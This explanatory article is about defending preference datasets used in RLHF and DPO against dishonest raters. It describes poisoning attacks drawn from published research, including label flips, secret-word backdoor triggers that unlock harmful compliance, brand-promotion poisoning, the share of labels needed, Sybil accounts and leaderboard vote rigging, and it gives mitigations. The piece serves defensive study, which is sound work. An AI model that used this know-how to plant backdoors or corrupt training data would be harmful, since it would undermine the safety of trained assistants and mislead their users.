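# Defending preference datasets against raters who poison them

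## How preference data are collected and what a dishonest rater can change

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two answers and a rater's statement of which answer is better. The rater may be a person or another AI model. Developers train language models on such data because many qualities they want in an answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, are easier to recognise than to write down as a rule. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference training as one of three methods that turn a raw language model into an assistant. The other two are imitating example answers and practising on problems whose solutions a program can check.

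Nobody can check a preference in that way, so preference training depends on raters reporting what they really think. Raters poison a dataset when they deliberately submit false judgements to change what a model learns. The effect of a false judgement depends on how it is used after the rater submits it.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to back up the photos on a phone. Answer A explains the phone's own settings and how to copy the files to a computer. Answer B recommends one paid storage service by name. A rater reads both, picks B and marks it "slightly better".

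*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such judgements for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the team split every ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. A rater who moves a favoured answer from the bottom of a nine-answer ranking to the top therefore reverses eight comparisons. The team averaged the training loss over all pairs from one prompt, so a long ranking counted for no more than a short one, though they grouped the pairs to prevent overfitting, not for security.

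Other teams collect several opinions on each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, required three to five independent raters per sample and kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. If one of five raters disagrees with the rest, this rule discards their judgement, whether they are lying or honest. The dataset also excludes any sample that even one rater marked as having no valid answer, so a single dishonest rater can remove any comparison they rate.

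The labels then go into a reward model, which is a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the scores of two answers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the rater chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice.

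The reward margin of a comparison is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. If the model already scores A one point above B, a label for A has a margin of +1 and a label for B has a margin of −1. The strength of a label's pull on the scores (the slope of the loss) equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite label. The label for A therefore pulls with a strength of 0.27 and the label for B with 0.73, nearly three times as much. A developer wants this when a rater is correcting the model's mistake, but it also gives a false label that contradicts the model more influence than an honest label on the same two answers.

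The stated margin is a separate quantity that records how strongly the rater says one answer is better. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) chose among four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta converted these levels to numbers (3, 2, 1 and 0 in one variant) and subtracted the number from the reward margin inside the loss, so that training kept pushing the scores apart until their difference exceeded the rater's stated margin. This made the reward model more accurate on pairs of clearly different quality, but it also lets raters gain influence by exaggerating. With these numbers, when two answers have equal scores, a label of "significantly better" pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for "negligibly better".

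The effect of exaggerating a preference's strength depends on the pipeline. Lambert notes that developers usually keep only the direction of a preference and discard its strength, and that Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3. When strength is discarded, exaggeration has no effect on the loss, but it can still matter earlier in the pipeline. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, uses the stated margins to choose which three judgements to keep.

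In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. No rater needs to see these answers. If enough labels have trained the reward model to give higher scores to answers that name the paid storage service, it may also do so on questions about documents or music.

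### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drift, and wrote down the language model that would achieve it exactly. They then solved that equation for the reward. The result is a reward that one can compute from the language model, with no second model to train:

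$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from that copy. The full equation has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and minimise that loss directly.

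A DPO comparison therefore has a reward margin too. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 6 and lowered that of the rejected one by 4, the margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the implied preference is 0.73, as before. Again, a label affects the model most when the model ranks the pair the opposite way from the rater.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and more stable training than RLHF. But DPO also removes a chance to catch poisoned data. In RLHF, a developer can test the reward model before using it to train the assistant, whereas in DPO a false label affects the assistant from the first training step.

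### Four reasons for an odd label

The rater who chose the answer with the paid service may have done so for any of several reasons. She may honestly find one concrete recommendation more useful than directions through the settings menu. She may have made an error, such as clicking the wrong side or thinking A was for a different phone. She may have put in little effort, choosing the second answer without reading either because she was tired and is paid by the task. Or the storage company may be paying her to choose it, which would make the label deliberate poisoning. The dataset holds the same entry, "B, slightly better", in all four cases, so no analysis of that entry alone can recover the reason.

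*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that preference data, unlike image labels, typically have no true answer, since different people may legitimately prefer different things. Shared instructions do not eliminate disagreement either. OpenAI's early experiments, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), found significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task the same way and were trying to be consistent.

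Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened and trained raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each label is an independent draw from the raters' shared opinion on that pair, honest raters take the minority side on between 16% and 27% of comparisons, depending on how evenly difficulty is spread across pairs. Suppose an attacker falsifies 10 of 1,000 labels, each against the majority view. Even at 16%, the honest raters contribute about 158 minority labels, so a defender who pulled out every minority label would find that about one in 17 was poisoned.

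These causes produce different patterns over many labels. Liu and colleagues model a low-effort rater as ignoring the content on a fraction of tasks and choosing either answer with equal probability. Such labels make the preferences in the data less clear without favouring anyone. An honest minority taste should show up again when the same rater sees a similar pair, whereas an accidental click should not. Poisoning is also consistent, so it can resemble a taste.

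### Contractor spam at Scale AI

Low-effort work can happen on a large scale. In June 2025, Sam Blum reported in the magazine *Inc.* on internal documents about Scale AI's work on training data for Google's Gemini models. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises his report as describing a flood of "spammy behavior" by unqualified contractors. Landymore relays the details in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, an article for the news site Futurism. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors swamped Bulba Experts, a programme for specialists, with gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated reasoning. A former manager told *Inc.* that nobody checked backgrounds or degrees, and that the company once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team. Many spammers got paid, and some of those the company removed came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

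The countermeasures were blunt. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect machine-written text, and memos called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Egypt. Excluding people by country takes work away from honest raters and does little to stop anyone who can disguise their location.

Scale AI spokesperson Joe Osborne told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that "clear safeguards" removed spam before anything went to customers (statement reproduced in *AI Management*, 2025). It is still unclear whether any of the material reached Google's models.

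The contributors in this case were spamming for money, and nobody in these accounts alleges that they tried to teach Gemini anything in particular. Much of the spam was written text rather than comparisons, so a defender cannot use the case to estimate a rate of false labels. The case is relevant to poisoning only because, if the former contractors are right, people with no qualifications got in, stayed in and returned after removal, and a saboteur could have done the same.

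Raters may still be under pressure to hurry. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to an October 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. In the same report, Thomas Le Bonniec of the research collective DiPLab, citing interviews with workers, said Outlier had offered bonuses of 100 to 200 US dollars for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which is about one task every seven minutes without sleep. Scale AI called the complaints and their claims unfounded and said its tools are for verifying identities and preventing fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*.

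### What an attacker may control

The weakest attacker is a single rater with one account, who sees only the tasks in their own queue and can submit only so many judgements a day. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways around these limits: creating fake accounts, bribing existing raters, entering through an outsourcing firm, or infecting users' devices with malware that answers in their name. Because each method has a cost, the paper limits its attacker to a fixed number of labels.

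Sybil accounts, many accounts under one person's control, are the simplest expansion on that list if accounts are easy to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in them on Facebook and WhatsApp. One trader claimed to obtain ten false Outlier accounts a day, and another man complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his. Sellers also supply residential proxies, which make a worker in Nairobi appear to be at a home address in Spain. The figures are the traders' own claims, and a reporter who paid one of them 100 dollars never received an account. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. The trade exists to obtain higher wages, and AlgorithmWatch found no poisoning. But it did find several workers sharing a single account, so even a long, clean record may not be the work of one person.

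Collusion is harder to catch with identity checks, because raters who coordinate their false judgements may each be a real person with a valid passport and only one account.

A labelling vendor, or a corrupt employee inside one, can do more than any rater, because a vendor can see and change the finished labels and decide who judges what. If a vendor's security is poor, outsiders can learn some of what it knows. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that a Business Insider investigation found at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals in public documents, open to anyone with the link. An attacker who has read the instructions knows what an honest judgement should look like.

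When a deployed product collects feedback from its users, such as through a button for choosing between two answers, anyone who can sign up can contribute preference data. An attacker often writes the prompt too, and so decides what the comparison is about.

### Flips, additions and targets

An attacker who can submit new comparisons can create a different kind of false data from one who can only flip labels. In a label flip, the attacker reports the worse answer as the better one on a comparison that the dataset's owner has already chosen. Wu and colleagues study label flips because, they argue, prompts and answers are usually fixed in advance and much harder to tamper with than labels. An attacker who submits new comparisons leaves the honest labels in place and has to outweigh them.

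To see the difference in a simplified case, suppose 100 honest raters judge the two answers about phone photos, 73 prefer A, and the reward model fits the totals exactly.

| What happens | Labels for A | Labels for B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater is honest | 73 | 27 | 0.99 |
| 20 of the 100 raters toss a coin | 68.4 | 31.6 | 0.77 |
| An attacker adds 20 new labels for B | 73 | 47 | 0.44 |
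| An attacker holds 20 of the 100 places and always picks B | 58.4 | 41.6 | 0.34 |
| An attacker rewrites 20 finished labels from A to B | 53 | 47 | 0.12 |

To put B ahead, the attacker needs to add 47 labels, take 32 of the raters' places or rewrite 24 labels. Rewriting requires the fewest changes because the attacker can skip labels that already favour B, but it requires access to the finished labels. Raters who choose at random shrink the gap but, on average, never reverse it, however many of them there are. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real datasets rarely hold 100 judgements of one pair and an attacker would have to spread the attack over many similar comparisons.

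Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attacker wants to make the model worse in general and needs false labels across the whole range of prompts. A targeted attacker gives false labels only for one topic, phrase or outcome and answers honestly everywhere else. Wu and colleagues consider attackers who promote a chosen outcome, as the storage company would, or demote one, such as a competitor's product. In their most extreme result, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for complete success.

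A rater who lies only about one topic can be harder for the dataset's owner to detect. If the rater paid by the storage company judges 1,000 comparisons and lies only on the 10 about backing up files, 99% of her judgments are honest. In an ordinary sample of her work, she may look better than an honest but tired colleague.

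## Deciding how large an attack to plan for

A check that catches one dishonest rater may fail against ten who work together, so the owner of a preference dataset has to decide how large an attack to prepare for. In some published experiments, researchers changed a model's behaviour by falsifying 0.5% of its comparisons, while in others they needed 5% or 25%. Most of this gap comes from differences in the attacker's goal, what the attacker could see, and whether the researchers measured the reward model or the finished assistant.

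### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a rater who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular word or phrase (the trigger). Their trigger was a secret word meant to make the assistant comply with any harmful request. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic about which answers are harmless. Poisoning 0.5% of these, or about 212, lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the word from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not.

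The assistant was harder to corrupt. After reinforcement learning, the secret word worked only if at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were false, and the larger model was no safer than the smaller one. But 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on a single harmful topic, or if the reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" and thought that falsifying 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They guessed that RLHF is robust because honest raters disagree so often that the training already has to tolerate many contradictory labels.

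*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack with a less dramatic goal, making answers longer, which costs customers more when a provider charges by length. The attack, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset for LLaMA-7B. The finished model gave longer answers than an unpoisoned one on 73% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). A cruder method of choosing which labels to flip produced longer answers on 57% of prompts. The attacker could see the entire dataset, which few raters can.

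Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added new comparisons instead of flipping labels. They tried to make an 11-billion-parameter model mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, favourably or unfavourably. The additions amounted to 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. They counted an attack as successful if the unwanted mentions kept increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers after three rounds of training, and 18 of 24 attacks met this standard. Praise was easier to produce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model worked the name into at least 95% of its answers, which any user would notice. This attacker also supplied the text of the answers and poisoned the examples the model first learned to imitate, so someone who only judges answers could do less than these results suggest.

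### More models and smaller shares

Each of these papers drew its main results from one or two models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 3% of the comparisons so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b.

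Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The increase also depended on the target. The same 3% poisoning rate raised Llama-3-8b's mentions of Trump by 86 points and its mentions of Tesla by only 6.

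Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the size of the effect, so the points fall on a straight line when one of the two quantities is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Rando and Tramèr saw their backdoor emerge in the assistant at 5%, but because the relation is gradual, a defender should not treat that figure as a threshold below which poisoning has no effect.

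Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, returned to the same Anthropic data and the same kind of backdoor, this time with DPO and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They concluded that 0.5% of the labels was enough if the attacker picked the most influential ones. Their detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4 rated how harmful Llama 2's answers were on a scale from 1 to 5:

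| Labels poisoned | Rating after two passes over the data | Rating after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, picked at random | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| 0.5%, picked for influence | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 4%, picked at random | 2.45 | 3.43 |
| 4%, picked for influence | 4.18 | 4.24 |

Poisoning 212 well-chosen labels did about as much harm as poisoning eight times as many at random, but only after five passes of training. On Mistral, another of the three models, a separate measure of harm was 1.62 after five passes with 0.5% of the labels poisoned and 4.57 with 1%. Serious damage seems to have begun somewhere between 0.5% and 1%, depending on the model and the length of training.

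### Why the thresholds disagree

The results conflict partly because they concern different stages of training. Using the same data and trigger, Rando and Tramèr needed ten times as many false comparisons to corrupt the assistant as to mislead the reward model. Their attacker could label the answers in the dataset but not the new ones that the assistant wrote during reinforcement learning, so distorted scores did not always carry over to the assistant. Wu and colleagues' 0.3% result also concerns reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages make it harder to poison efficiently than DPO.

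The attacker's goal seems to matter even more. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, an attacker who could use a trigger needed to poison about 0.5% of the labels, while one who wanted harmful answers without a trigger needed about 25%, even when picking the most influential labels. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a result that helps explain the difference.

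If training has already produced exactly the model the attacker wants, the honest comparisons that contradict it will pull it back, and the attacker has to cancel that pull. In the earlier example, the two possible labels pulled in opposite directions with strengths of 0.27 and 0.73, so flipping the label changes the pull by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. The two strengths always add up to 1 because they are the probabilities of the only two choices.

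Yang and colleagues work with a simplified version of DPO in which a list of numbers, treated as an arrow of length at most 1, describes each answer. The effect of a flip is then DPO's drift penalty $\beta$ times the difference between the two arrows, which has a length of at most 2. One flip can thus cancel at most $2\beta$. If $G$ is the total pull against the attacker's model, then

$$\text{number of flips} \geq \frac{G}{2\beta}$$

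With $\beta = 0.1$ and $G = 20$, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The actual number may be much higher, because flipping the available labels may not push in the direction the attacker needs. Sometimes no set of flips will work.

This suggests why planting a trigger takes few poisoned comparisons. If hardly any honest comparisons contain the secret word, few of them count against the behavior the attacker wants when it appears. Harmful behavior on every prompt contradicts most of a safety dataset, and each additional honest comparison adds to $G$.

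Yang and colleagues also tested their methods on real preference data, with attacks of 7 flips among 50 comparisons (14%) and 10 among 401 (2.5%). They built these cases so that a successful set of flips was sure to exist, then checked whether their methods could find it. The percentages therefore don't measure how much poison a real dataset can tolerate.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses a far more ambitious attacker, who adds comparisons until training produces a particular model almost exactly, across the whole range of prompts. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the original dataset, so twice as much honest data requires twice as much poison. That is reassuring if the attacker wants to replace the assistant's whole behaviour, but we can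 infer little from it about a storage company that wants a recommendation on one topic.

DPO may not always be easier to poison than RLHF. Nika and colleagues' results suggest that the further the attacker's model is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near the starting model compared with RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO more vulnerable to a backdoor, but they compared their results with Rando and Tramèr's published ones, most of which came from a single pass of reinforcement learning. A developer cannot safely rely on choosing either method as a defence.

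The attacker's access explains another part of the gap. To pick the most influential labels, the attacker in the DPO experiments needed the whole dataset and a model already trained on it. The most influential labels often differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An ordinary rater sees only one queue and may not know which model the data will train, so they are closer to the random attacker. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, even a well-informed choice of comparisons made little difference to the reward model, so the benefit of access may be specific to DPO.

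Even when Fu and colleagues kept the share, the training method and the type of goal fixed, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.07 to 97.5 percentage points depending on the model and the target. A threshold measured on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict the threshold for another.

### From shares to people

Percentages can make an attack sound larger than it is. Suppose 200 raters split 100,000 comparisons evenly, so each labels 500. Poisoning 0.3% of the dataset then means corrupting 300 comparisons, or three-fifths of one rater's output.

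| False share of the dataset | False comparisons | Raters needed if all their labels are false | Raters needed if one label in ten is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 300 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 1 | 10 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 6 | 60 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 50 | 500, more than the whole pool |

Poisoning 5% of the comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical, takes ten accounts in this pool. The trader who told AlgorithmWatch that he could get ten false Outlier accounts a day could supply them in one day, if he was telling the truth. But ten raters who lie on every comparison are fairly easy to spot. If each rater lies on only one comparison in ten to make the false labels harder to spot, the attacker needs 100 accounts, half the pool. Even a check that only forces attackers to lie less often therefore increases the number of accounts they need.

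The example also assumes that all raters do the same amount of work. A rater who judges 3,000 comparisons controls 3% of the dataset, so an owner should do this calculation with the real workloads, starting with the busiest raters.

For a targeted attack, the poisoned share of the topic matters more than the poisoned share of the dataset. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons are about backing up files. Falsifying 300 of them poisons 0.3% of the dataset and 30% of the topic. But if the owner assigns comparisons at random, each rater sees only about five backup comparisons, so the storage company would need about 60 raters to falsify 300.

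This protection disappears if raters write their own prompts, because one person can then ask about backups 300 times. Rando and Tramèr note that in the Anthropic data they used, the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. Writing prompts also lets a rater insert a trigger. Fixing the prompts in advance makes a trigger attack harder but does not rule it out, since an ordinary word can serve as the trigger. Wang and colleagues used "How" at the start of a question, and their poisoned model gave longer answers than the unpoisoned one on 70% of prompts starting with that word, compared with 54% of other prompts.

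### Why overall accuracy is a poor alarm

A developer might expect poisoning to show up as a fall in the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with honest labels on comparisons kept back for testing. Rando and Tramèr's results for the 7-billion-parameter reward model show how wrong this can be:

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the secret word |
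|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Other attacks were equally hard to detect from performance scores. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models agreed with ordinary preferences about 72% of the time, with or without the poison, and RankPoison lowered accuracy on safety comparisons only from 69.9% to 69.0%. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs made an attack more successful while the model's benchmark score still improved.

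A targeted attack on an ordinary topic lowers overall accuracy too little to notice. Suppose the topic makes up 1% of a test set of 2,200 comparisons, and accuracy on it falls from 73% to 28%. Overall accuracy then drops by 0.45 percentage points, which can't be distinguished from chance variation because the standard error is about 0.95 points. But on the 22 comparisons about the topic, the number of correct answers falls from about 16 to 6. Testing each topic separately can reveal the attack if the test set has enough comparisons on the targeted topic. It cannot reveal an attack triggered by a secret word if no test prompt contains that word.

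It also helps to measure things an attacker might want to change. RankPoison barely affected accuracy, but it made the finished model's answers more than a third longer on average, which a developer tracking answer length would have seen. Developers can also count mentions of companies, products and politicians.

### Writing down a threat assumption

A threat assumption describes the largest attack that a defence is supposed to withstand. It should be specific enough for someone else to simulate the attack and see whether the defence works. Here is how the owner of the 200-rater dataset might describe the storage company:

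| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of accounts | The company controls 6 of the 200, through bribery or false identities. |
| Share of labels | These accounts submit 3,000 labels, or 3% of the dataset. With random assignment, about 30 of them concern backups. |
| Coordination | All six follow the same instructions and can compare the tasks they receive. |
| Knowledge of the checks | They have read the rating guidelines and know that the owner mixes in gold questions (comparisons with an answer the owner already knows), but not which ones these are. |
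| Target | They want the assistant to recommend the paid service to people asking about backups, and they judge everything else honestly. |

The entries must be consistent with each other. Six accounts with 500 comparisons each cannot falsify 5% of this dataset, and an attacker who lies only about backups will falsify far less than 3%. The owner should also state which model and training method the test will use and what would count as a successful attack, such as the service appearing in 10% of answers about backups.

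It seems sensible to plan, at a minimum, for one rater whose labels are all false. That rater would supply 0.5% of the labels in this pool, enough to mislead Rando and Tramèr's reward models and, with unusually good access, to affect models trained with DPO. A second scenario might have six to ten coordinated accounts supplying 3% to 5% of the labels, the range in which most of the experiments succeeded. These numbers assume a fixed pool of raters. If anyone can sign up and give feedback, as on the public leaderboards where people have rigged votes, the number of accounts an attacker controls depends on how hard it is to open another one.

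If raters can write prompts, the assumed attack size must account for this. Suppose the storage company's six raters spend a tenth of their work writing and labeling their own prompts about backups. They then submit 300 false labels on the topic, while everyone else submits about 970 honest ones, and their share of the labels on backups rises from 3% to 24%.

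## Limiting how much one person can submit

Before anyone starts rating, the owner decides who may open an account, how many comparisons one account may judge, who picks those comparisons and how many people judge each one. These choices partly determine how much damage the storage company's six accounts can do. The owner can make them without knowing who is lying, so they also limit attackers that later checks miss.

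### Caps and identity checks

A cap limits how many labels one account can contribute. Without one, even an ordinary rater may supply a worrying share of the data. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 143 people produced the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's preference dataset, an average of 0.7% each. Rando and Tramèr, who worked with part of that data, misled their reward models by poisoning 0.5% of what they used.

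A tighter cap requires more raters, all of whom need training. With a cap of 100 labels per rater, the example dataset of 100,000 comparisons would need at least 1,000 raters instead of 200. Capping each rater's comparisons per topic can be cheaper. If raters write their own prompts and can submit only 10 comparisons per topic, the storage company would need 30 accounts to submit 300 comparisons about backups.

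Caps apply to each account, so an attacker can get around them by opening several accounts (Sybil accounts). Workers also have ordinary reasons to open new accounts. *AVeCQ* (2023), a design for anonymous crowdsourcing, gives the example of a worker with a low quality score who starts again under a new identity to qualify for more tasks. In this design, a trusted authority registers each worker and signs a certificate. With each submission, the worker includes a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid certificate, without revealing who they are.

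The scheme is no more reliable than the authority's registration checks. It also cannot be used to check whether the registered person is still the one doing the work, which matters because AlgorithmWatch found shared accounts. An owner who relies on identity checks should repeat some of them later and look for rater accounts whose payments go to the same bank account.

### Who chooses the comparisons

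Suppose the owner has three people judge each of the 100,000 comparisons, so that each of the 200 raters judges 1,500. If raters can choose their own tasks, the storage company needs only two accounts to outvote the third rater on all 1,000 comparisons about backups. If the owner assigns tasks at random, there is only about a one-in-seven chance that both accounts will judge the same backup comparison even once.

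Unlimited skipping undoes much of this protection, because a rater can skip every comparison that isn't about backups. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public leaderboards stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting on them. But forbidding skips would make honest raters guess about subjects they don't understand. A reasonable compromise is to allow skips but count each rater's skips by topic.

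Hiding which model wrote each answer makes it harder for a rater to favour one developer. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of answers, reveals the models' names only after the vote and filters out conversations that mention them. But models have recognisable styles. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell whether an answer came from a particular model, with over 95% accuracy for most models, when they chose the prompt. Hiding the source therefore works better when the dataset's owner writes the prompts. It does not stop the storage company, because the company's name appears in the answer itself.

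### How much a second and third opinion help

When several people judge the same comparison, the owner can keep the majority's choice (the median, when there are only two options). Suppose a share $p$ of raters is malicious, they all vote for the same wrong answer, and honest raters always agree. With random assignment, the attackers control a majority of three if they hold two or three of the places:

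$$P(\text{attackers win}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

The same reasoning for five raters gives the last column below.

| Malicious raters | One rater per comparison | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Overlap is most useful against a small group of malicious raters. If 5% of raters are malicious and there are 100,000 comparisons, going from one rater per comparison to three prevents about 4,275 false results and requires 200,000 extra labels, or 47 labels per false result prevented. Going from three to five requires another 200,000 labels but prevents only about 609 more false results, or 328 labels each.

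Those labels can take a lot of time. The graduate students who checked a sample of votes for Chiang and colleagues spent three to five minutes on each comparison, including looking up facts. At four minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 6,700 hours of work with one rater per comparison, 20,000 with three and 33,000 with five.

The owner can get the same result as a three-rater majority vote with fewer labels by asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the result. If raters agree 72.6% of the time, as Ouyang and colleagues' raters did, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per comparison instead of three.

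Unfortunately, honest disagreement removes much of the benefit. The next table assumes that honest raters take the minority side 16% of the time on every comparison, the lower of the two figures derived earlier from that agreement rate. It gives the share of results that contradict the honest majority's view:

| Malicious raters | One rater per comparison | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
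| None | 16.0% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 32.8% | 25.2% | 20.2% |

Overlap still reduces the total number of wrong results, but it no longer does much to reduce the errors that attackers add. When 5% of raters are malicious, they add 4.2 percentage points of error with one rater per comparison and 3.7 with three. When 20% are malicious, they add about 17 points with one rater and 18 with three. One attacker on a panel of three now needs only one of the other two raters to take the minority side, which happens 29% of the time.

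The problem is likely to be worst on open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had five clear criteria and unlimited time, but their agreement was low on every criterion and sometimes worse than chance.

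Sybil accounts further weaken overlap because the attackers' chance of winning a panel grows faster than their share of the pool. If they hold 10 of 200 accounts and open 40 more, their share of the pool rises from 5% to 21%, but the share of three-person panels where they hold a majority rises from 0.7% to 11%, even if honest raters always agree. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes how a platform may also reject honest people's work when one person's accounts share answers on the same task. An owner who automatically penalises whoever loses the vote could remove the honest raters.

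### What it takes to move a model on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented live case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking. Arena is a public leaderboard, not a training set, so the numbers below don't show how many false labels would corrupt a model. But according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company shares conversations with the providers of unreleased models to help improve those models.

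In 2025, two research teams studied how an attacker could promote a chosen model. Both simulated their attacks on about 1.7 million past votes, without affecting the live ranking. Huang and colleagues counted votes separately from interactions, which they defined as all the prompts an attacker submits, including those where the chosen model doesn't appear and the attacker abstains.

| Change in the model's rank | Votes | Interactions |
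|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Chatbot Arena pairs models at random, so an attacker needs about 65 interactions for each vote on the model they want to promote. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that random pairing protects the ranking less than this suggests. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the promoted model's rank. In their simulations, attackers who used every comparison they saw improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

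Fleisig and colleagues could move many models up two or three places on a leaderboard by adding fewer than 2,000 false votes to a dataset of about 100,000. The number of false votes they needed grew only roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so a larger leaderboard gives some protection.

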